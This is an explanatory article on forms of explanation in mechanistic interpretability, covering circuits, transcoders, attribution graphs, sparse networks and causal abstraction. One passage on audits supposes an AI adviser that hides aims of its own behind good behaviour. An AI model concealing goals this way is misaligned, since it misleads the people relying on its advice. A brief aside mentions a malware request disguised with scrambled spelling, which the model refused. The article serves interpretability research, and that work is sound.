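# Forms of explanation in mechanistic interpretability

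## What an explanation of a neural network has to specify

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing its internal workings. It is needed because, in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A programmer who writes a chess program chooses every rule in it, but a developer who trains a neural network chooses only a general layout and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on its training examples.

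Researchers disagree about what form an explanation of a neural network's mechanisms should take. Some offer a diagram of the parts that matter, while others offer an algorithm, an English sentence, a mathematical proof, or an estimate with an argument that later findings may overturn. Whatever its form, an explanation has to specify exactly what it accounts for and how anyone could tell if it were wrong.

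### The parts of a network

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a piece of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of stages called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron produces one output number. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and the incoming numbers are 3 and 4, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. If the incoming numbers are 3 and 7, the sum is −1, so it outputs 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with each input.

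Most language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. Its neurons work on one token's list at a time, while its attention heads carry information between tokens. To update a token's list, a head scores each token it can draw on, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by the scores. A typical transformer layer has several attention heads and a block of neurons. In a model that writes text, the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

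Early researchers hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, and parts of some networks do have recognisable functions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that was trained only to label whole pictures but learned to represent windows, wheels and car bodies as intermediate steps in recognising cars. A property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of wheels, is called a feature. But features and neurons seldom correspond one to one. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads.

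The leading account of why it happens is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (separate numbers in its list of activations), provided that each feature is present on only a small share of inputs. For example, suppose a network has to store three features in two activations, which may be negative. Two numbers fix a point in a plane, so each feature can have its own direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the others, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first activation changes whenever any of the three features appears, so someone who watches it alone sees a response to three unrelated things. A later neuron can still recover each feature. One with weights 1 and 0 outputs 1 when only the first feature is present. When only one of the others is present, the sum is −0.5, which the rule about negative numbers turns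 into zero. But when the first feature appears together with one of the others, the output drops from 1 to 0.5, so storing features this way is useful only if they rarely appear together.

On this view, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a single neuron is one axis of that space. Sharkey and colleagues (January 2025) left open whether superposition is a true account of networks or only a useful one. The word "feature" is confusing because researchers use it for both the direction and the property it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the two with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. They call the direction the *vehicle* and what it represents, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge, the *content*. A researcher can find out which contents a network represents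 without finding out where it stores them, or the reverse.

### Complete knowledge without understanding

No one claims to understand a neural network just because they have its weights, even though the weights are enough to compute its exact output on any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out how unusual this access is. Interpretability researchers can observe without measurement error, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any internal value at any time, as if a physicist could see and move every atom.

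In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a network f and an input x for which f(x) = y. They define the *straightforward explanation* as the computational trace, the record of everything the network computes between x and y. Every network has such a trace for every input, and the trace amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y.

They then compare the trace with a list of virtues that philosophers of science look for in explanations. The trace is accurate, precise and free of contradictions, it follows causes from start to finish, and anyone can check it. It does badly on the rest. It is no shorter than the calculation itself, and it yields no new predictions. The trace for one sentence has no bearing on the trace for the next, even where the network handles both in the same way, and neither trace appeals to any general law about networks. The trace is also easy to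 vary, because a small change to a single weight typically doesn't change the network's performance, so hardly any single line of the trace is essential.

The weights can be used to predict every output, but only by running the network. Running it on one input shows how the network treats that input, but not how it will treat inputs that nobody has tried, which are nearly all possible inputs for a system that accepts any text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary as the most important virtues of an explanation, and the trace has none of the three.

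Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression, but they add that a shorter description is not always easier to understand, as a zip file shows. An explanation has to shorten the description by using a regularity that a person can grasp and reuse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also place the trace of a network's computation on a scale from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers can inspect a neural network's implementation directly, but they lack its algorithm.

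### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation of a neural network as a valid mechanistic one if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the network, not the software around it. A language model returns probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that picks a token from those probabilities, feeds it back in, and may also search the web or consult other models. Someone who explains a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is explaining the system. The condition's proposers admit that people deal with systems, and that an account of the network alone may explain little when much of the work happens outside it. They also grant that the restriction comes more from the history of the field than from logic.

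*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Saying that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen gives a chain of causes, but the explanation is not ontic because there is no aether. In networks, the entities whose existence is in doubt are features, since nobody can see one directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation in language models. For a pattern of activations to represent positive sentiment, it must carry information about sentiment. The network must also use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. Finally, it must be possible to mislead the network by inserting the pattern where it does not belong, so that the network treats a hostile review as a friendly one. The last two tests require an *intervention*, which is a deliberate change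 to an internal value to see what happens.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation runs step by step from cause to effect with no gaps. The law that metals expand when heated explains why a hot rod is longer, but not how heat lengthens it. Heat makes the atoms vibrate harder and move further apart. A correlation explains even less. Ice cream sales rise on days with shark attacks because hot weather brings out both swimmers and customers.

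An explanation is *falsifiable* if a test could contradict its predictions. For example, the claim that a network uses a certain direction to judge reviews is falsifiable, because it implies that deleting the direction will make its judgements worse.

The computational trace meets all four conditions, so they determine what counts as a mechanistic explanation but not which explanations are good. The ontic condition is the hardest to defend because it suggests that a network has real parts to discover. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists do not have to choose between organs, cells and molecules. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

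All of these researchers want more than an account of which inputs produce which outputs. Two procedures can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one by one, and another by computing n(n+1)/2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness (the match between an explanation and the network). *Behavioural* faithfulness means that their outputs agree, and *explanatory* faithfulness means that their intermediate steps agree too. They also argue that purely behavioural explanations become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, because the space of inputs is so large that any such explanation must either skip big regions of it or lump unlike cases together.

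The line between behavioural and mechanistic explanation is blurry. Sharkey and colleagues mention that some image classifiers have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A researcher who thought to check could discover this without examining the network's internals, by showing it a fish on a plate. Williams and colleagues argue that careful study of behaviour, especially of odd cases and failures, identifies what needs a mechanistic explanation and narrows down the possible mechanisms. Interventions also rely on behaviour, since researchers usually measure their effects as changes in output.

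### Three choices behind every explanation

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis at the time, parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from the study of neural networks, where common methods return plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, used to answer questions about it, and stating three choices that researchers otherwise leave implicit.

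Specifying an explanation involves three choices. The first is a distribution μ over questions, which sets how much each question counts. A question may be about what the network does without intervention ("what does it output on this sentence?") or under intervention ("what would it output if this activation were zero?"). The second is the class E of objects allowed as explanations, such as all possible sub-networks or all short programs, which determines the form of explanation. The third is an error measure D, which gives the distance between the explanation's answer and the true one.

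With these in hand one can score any candidate. Let C be the network together with the range of inputs on which its behaviour needs explaining (the *target behaviour*). For a question q, write q(C) for the true answer and S(q) for the answer that candidate e supplies. The score is the average error:

L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D( q(C), S(q) )

The best explanation is the member of the class E with the lowest L. If even that member has a high L, E contains no adequate explanation. Several incompatible members may also tie for the lowest L.

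A linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field, shows how an explanation can supply the required details. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT, an older language model from Google, represents the sentiment of film reviews. The researcher runs sentences from reviews through BERT, records the activations at one layer, and averages them over the tokens to get one list of numbers, v, per sentence. The probe multiplies each entry of v by a separate learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the sentence as positive if the total is above zero.

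Here μ contains only one type of question: given the activations for this sentence, is the review positive? The class E contains all linear classifiers, one for each setting of the probe's parameters. If D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, L is the share of sentences the probe gets wrong.

Each choice limits what a good score can mean. Because μ includes no interventions, a successful probe meets only the first of Harding's three tests. It shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not whether the network uses it. Because E contains only linear classifiers, the probe will miss sentiment that the network stores in a form they can't detect. The error rate also needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this experiment with 1,000 sentences, using 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights for comparison. The probe on the trained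 model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but its accuracy was not significantly different from that of probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in the later layers.

A companion experiment suggests that a probe's success can come partly from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer has acted. The experiment used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With randomised layers on top of the same embeddings, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the random layers, clearly so by the last layer, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings. A researcher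 who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited all of it to the layers.

No setting of μ, E and D is correct for every purpose. A researcher can still choose the setting under which their preferred explanation does best, but the scheme makes that choice visible to readers.

### What people want explanations for

Which questions belong in μ and how much error is acceptable depend on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a crude explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more detailed one. Five uses recur in the literature.

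The most general use of an explanation is to predict how a network will act on inputs unlike any that its developers have tested. A second is repair, where an engineer who has found the mechanism behind a fault changes that mechanism and leaves the rest of the network alone. Auditors want to know whether a model has aims that its good behaviour conceals. An AI adviser might recommend a share for reasons of its own, for example, and a record of sound past advice would not reassure them. For failures too rare to turn up in testing, people want an upper bound on the failure rate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss one method that converts an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy. Scientists hope to learn from models that outperform them, for instance by extracting new knowledge about proteins from a network that predicts their shapes.

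## Circuits and feature graphs

Many explanations of neural networks are wiring diagrams, called circuits, which list the parts that matter for a behaviour and the connections between them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph responsible for a given task. The class E of allowed explanations is then the set of all subgraphs. Most questions in μ concern interventions, such as how disabling a given part changes the output.

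The nodes can also be larger or smaller than neurons. Early circuits for language models used whole attention heads, while later ones used features. The choice affects how readable a circuit is and how much of the network it covers.

### Finding a circuit by intervention

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published the best-known early circuit in a language model. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

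The search starts with a narrow behaviour and a number that measures it. Wang and colleagues used the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Logits are the scores that a language model converts into probabilities.

The researcher then disables one component at a time and measures again. The simplest way is to set the component's activations to zero, but later layers may never receive zeros in normal use, so the metric could fall just because their input is abnormal. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average activation over many texts (mean ablation) or its activation on a different sentence (activation patching). To test a connection, they change only what one component passes to another.

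Researchers discard components that barely affect the metric, and the remaining ones form the candidate circuit. Wang and colleagues kept 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and a last group copies the other name to the output.

Finally, the researcher disables everything outside the circuit and checks whether the circuit can do the task alone. Let F(S) be the metric when only the components in the set S work normally, M the set of all components, and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues used three tests:

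- *Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). Their circuit kept 87% of the full model's score difference.
- *Completeness* requires the circuit and the network to respond alike to further damage. For every subset K of C, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
- *Minimality* requires every component to earn its place. For each component v in C, there should be some K for which removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

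Suppose two heads, A and B, both copy the right name, and either is enough alone. A circuit containing only A is faithful but not complete, because disabling A breaks the circuit, but the full network can still use B. The circuit containing both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because removing A has an effect once B is removed, even though it has none while B is present. GPT-2 small has such backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones. The tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality mostly supported the published circuit, but also exposed gaps in it.

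Another weakness of circuits made of attention heads is that a label such as "copies names" may hold only for the task studied, since heads are often polysemantic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to look for smaller units.

### Replacing neurons with features

The usual tool for finding such units is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations a₁, a₂, and so on, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the basic version, with every direction fixed at length 1, training minimises the average of

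loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

over a large sample of text. The first term is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original. The second penalises feature activations, which are never negative, and the constant λ sets how heavily.

The penalty is necessary because a large dictionary can reconstruct the same activations in many ways. Take the three directions from the earlier example of superposition, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the activations (−1, 1.74). Two units of the second direction reproduce these activations exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. One unit of the first, three of the second and one of the third also reproduce them exactly, but with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the solution with a single active feature. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

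A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the next layer transforms them. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. It can therefore replace the block, with readable features in place of polysemantic neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and of all later ones. Let x^ℓ be a token's activations on entering layer ℓ, and y^ℓ the true output of the neurons there. The transcoder computes

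a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = the sum, over all layers k up to and including ℓ, of W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

where the W's are tables of learned weights and JumpReLU turns any number below a threshold into zero. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · aᵢ^ℓ)

with c another constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second term is roughly a count of active features. It includes the length of each feature's decoder weights, ‖W_dec,i‖, because otherwise the transcoder could escape the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging those weights.

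The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for the neurons' output at every layer. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested it only on prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. The mismatch arises partly because each layer's errors feed into the next.

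To study a single prompt, they correct those errors by adding back the exact difference between the transcoder's output and the true output at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns (the weights with which heads mix information between tokens) and certain scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version, called the *local* replacement model, reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the corrections would produce it even with a useless transcoder.

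The attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. With attention and scaling fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another involves only multiplication by constants and addition. The edge from a source s to a target t therefore has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if a source has activation 2 and its weight to the target is 1.5, the edge contributes 3. If another feature contributes −1 and an error node 0.5, the total is 2.5, and the target activates if that exceeds its threshold.

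Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues make all edge strengths positive, rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1, and arrange them in a matrix A. The strengths of two-step paths are then the entries of A², those of three-step paths the entries of A³, and the total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

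with I the identity matrix. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups with similar roles, called supernodes, by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A model could do this in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

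In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of "Austin". Direct edges also run from Dallas to Austin, so the graph contains a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas supernode weakened Texas and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that were not capitals.

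The researchers then repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

An intervention's effects on other features are weaker evidence than its effects on the model's answers. The procedure holds the layers before a chosen point at their altered values, so any effect the graph predicts in those layers is bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the answers. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects. However, Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest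 effect.

Predictions about exact outputs are less reliable. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contains one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

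Other researchers have since built tools for making such graphs. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs and runs interventions on models that already have transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling, and was tested on the Dallas question with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Altering the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%, which resembles the effect of inhibiting "say a capital" in Haiku. When the "Dallas Texas" cluster was altered, "Austin" remained the top answer, but at only 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. Altering many of the other clusters, whose labels referred to other states and their capitals, hardly affected the output.

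### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even in those they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some graphs fail because of error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs or meaning of their own. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

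Holding the attention patterns fixed creates another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that a head attended to that word because the word before it was "Aunt". When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the letter B to a feature that marks the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

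Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can help explain the model's behavior. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know why those "can't answer" features stayed off.

A more basic worry is that the transcoder may not compute its outputs in the same way as the neurons it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement),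 but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy across a few layers than across many.

Even a perfect attribution graph would be a causal account of only one next-token prediction on one prompt. Wang and colleagues' circuit applies to a family of similar sentences, but it doesn't cover what the same heads do on other inputs.

Part of the connection between two transcoder features is the same for every prompt, so a transcoder could in principle support a more general account. But millions of features read from and write to the same activations, so nearly all of them are connected, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together, though this weighting misses cases where one feature keeps another inactive.

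They had more success with arithmetic, where they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Most connections then made sense. Running every sum also exposed labelling mistakes. They had concluded from ordinary text that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This method can't be used for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, because nobody can list every input.

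The features may also be too specific to support general claims. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid having to translate a network into features by training networks whose own parts are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

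They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to switch off, minimising both task error and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activation. At the same level of task performance, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks of comparable ability. Disabling a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

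The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

A second circuit allowed the researchers to predict the network's errors on new inputs, which is a harder test than reproducing known outputs. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the network detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete network did make this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability.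 The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

These are favourable cases, though. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and each task took a researcher about a day. On harder tasks, many nodes still had several roles. The researchers also consider mean ablation an imperfect test of faithfulness. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models.

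One way to avoid this problem may be to train a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense network, which became much more likely to write single quotation marks. The effect was weaker in another task. They call these results preliminary.

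A follow-up asked whether the individual weights of sparse networks have a consistent role across all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules, as Python functions, to identify those places. They restored the weight only where a rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned (recovery), then restored it only where the rule did not apply (inverse). The score is

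score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

For instance, a rule with a recovery of 0.8 and an inverse of 0.1 scores 0.8. Rules had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions in the text.

The strictest version of the test used ten fresh samples of text. In the network from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights passed, as did 9.6% in a second sparse network trained on simple stories. The figures were 1.5% for a dense version of the second network and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no reliable short description. Even a rule that passes describes only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

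### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition also starts from the weights but applies to networks that already exist. It treats a network's weights as a sum of simpler components and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few of them. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have the weights

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where each semicolon starts a new row. If the two inputs are equal, the second component contributes nothing, and if they are equal and opposite, the first contributes nothing. Each component therefore has a clear role, one for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference. But none of the four original weights can be removed in either case without changing the output.

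Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. The method splits a network's weights into components. It trains them to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to work with only a few active on any input. They tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that stored five features in two activations, where it recovered a component for each feature. Bushnaq and colleagues followed with stochastic parameter decomposition later that year. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a decomposition of the weights to find circuits.

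Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that hardly any single weight in dense networks had a describable role, which supports the motivation for this work. However, they point out that a learned decomposition may reflect its training objective more than the network's computation. Gao and colleagues make a similar criticism of circuits built from activation features. Sparse networks avoid this problem because researchers can study their weights directly, but unless the bridges work well, the resulting circuits explain a network built for study rather than the one people use.

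## Algorithms matched to the network by intervention

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but a researcher still has to work out what those parts compute. Another form of explanation starts with a simple algorithm and maps each of its variables to some of the network's activations. Changing those activations should change the network's output in the same way that changing the variable changes the algorithm's output. If this holds in every case, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

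### Swapping an intermediate value

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. One possible algorithm computes an intermediate variable, S = x + y, and then outputs S + z. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network uses this algorithm and stores S in a group of activations, G.

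The test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input, such as (4, 5, 6), and records the activations in G. They then run it on a *base* input, such as (1, 2, 3), but overwrite G with the recorded values and compute the remaining layers as usual. Next they make the same swap in the algorithm. S is 9 on the source input, so using that value in the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the result supports the hypothesis. If it still outputs 6, the later layers are not using what changed in G.

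A single success proves little, because a network that stored y + z in G would also output 12 here (1 + 11). The researcher therefore repeats the test on many pairs of inputs and computes the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), which is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For example:

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network storing x + y in G | Network storing y + z in G |
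|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (0, 5, 9) | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (1, 7, 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 0, 1) | (3, 3, 3) | 7 | 7 | 11 |

On these four pairs, the network that stores x + y has an IIA of 100%, and the network that stores y + z has an IIA of 50%. The 50% is a chance result of the small sample. Over all possible pairs of inputs, a network that stores y + z would match the algorithm only 6.7% of the time. Both networks add correctly on every ordinary input, so telling them apart requires intervening.

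Each explanation in the class E pairs an algorithm with a map, and the questions in μ are interchange interventions. If the error D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the average error L is 1 − IIA.

### The consistency condition

The general definition uses a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, require that for every input x and every intervention that sets some activations I to values i,

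τ( N with I set to i, run on x ) = A with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x)

where N is the network and A the algorithm. On the left, the network computes and the map then translates the result. On the right, the map translates the input and the intervention, and the algorithm then computes. The condition is that both routes lead to the same place. Real networks rarely satisfy it exactly, so researchers use IIA as a measure of how nearly they do. They also usually restrict the interventions to values that the network produces on actual inputs.

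*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the two routes does not by itself show where the network stores each variable. The usual definition therefore also requires that each variable have its own group of activations, that the groups not overlap, and that any remaining activations correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

The 2021 study applied the method to two networks trained to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. The sentences contained words such as "every", "some" and "not every", and a known tree-shaped algorithm gave the right answers. A network based on BERT got 88% of the test questions right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm's structure, but revealed no such structure in the LSTM. A probe could not have established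 this because it does not intervene on the network.

### Learning the map by gradient descent

The 2021 method looked for each variable in a separate set of neurons, which meant trying many possible sets. It could also miss variables that the network spreads over several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a small example of the second problem. Their network decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It has two internal neurons,

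h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is right for all four possible inputs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ represents the first input, and tests this with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's would make the algorithm answer "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the sum after the swap is 1.54 and the answer is "false". The guess fails because h₁ and h₂ are x₁ and x₂ rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the neurons take the values 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true" as predicted.

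*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many rotated dimensions each variable should have. The search begins with an arbitrary rotation. For many pairs of inputs, it rotates the activations, swaps the chosen dimensions, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. Training then adjusts the rotation, but never the network's weights, to minimise

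loss = − Σ log p(y)

where y is the algorithm's output after the same swap and p(y) is the probability that the network gives it. Finally, the researcher measures IIA on new pairs. Wu and colleagues, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), extended the method to learn the number of dimensions as well and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

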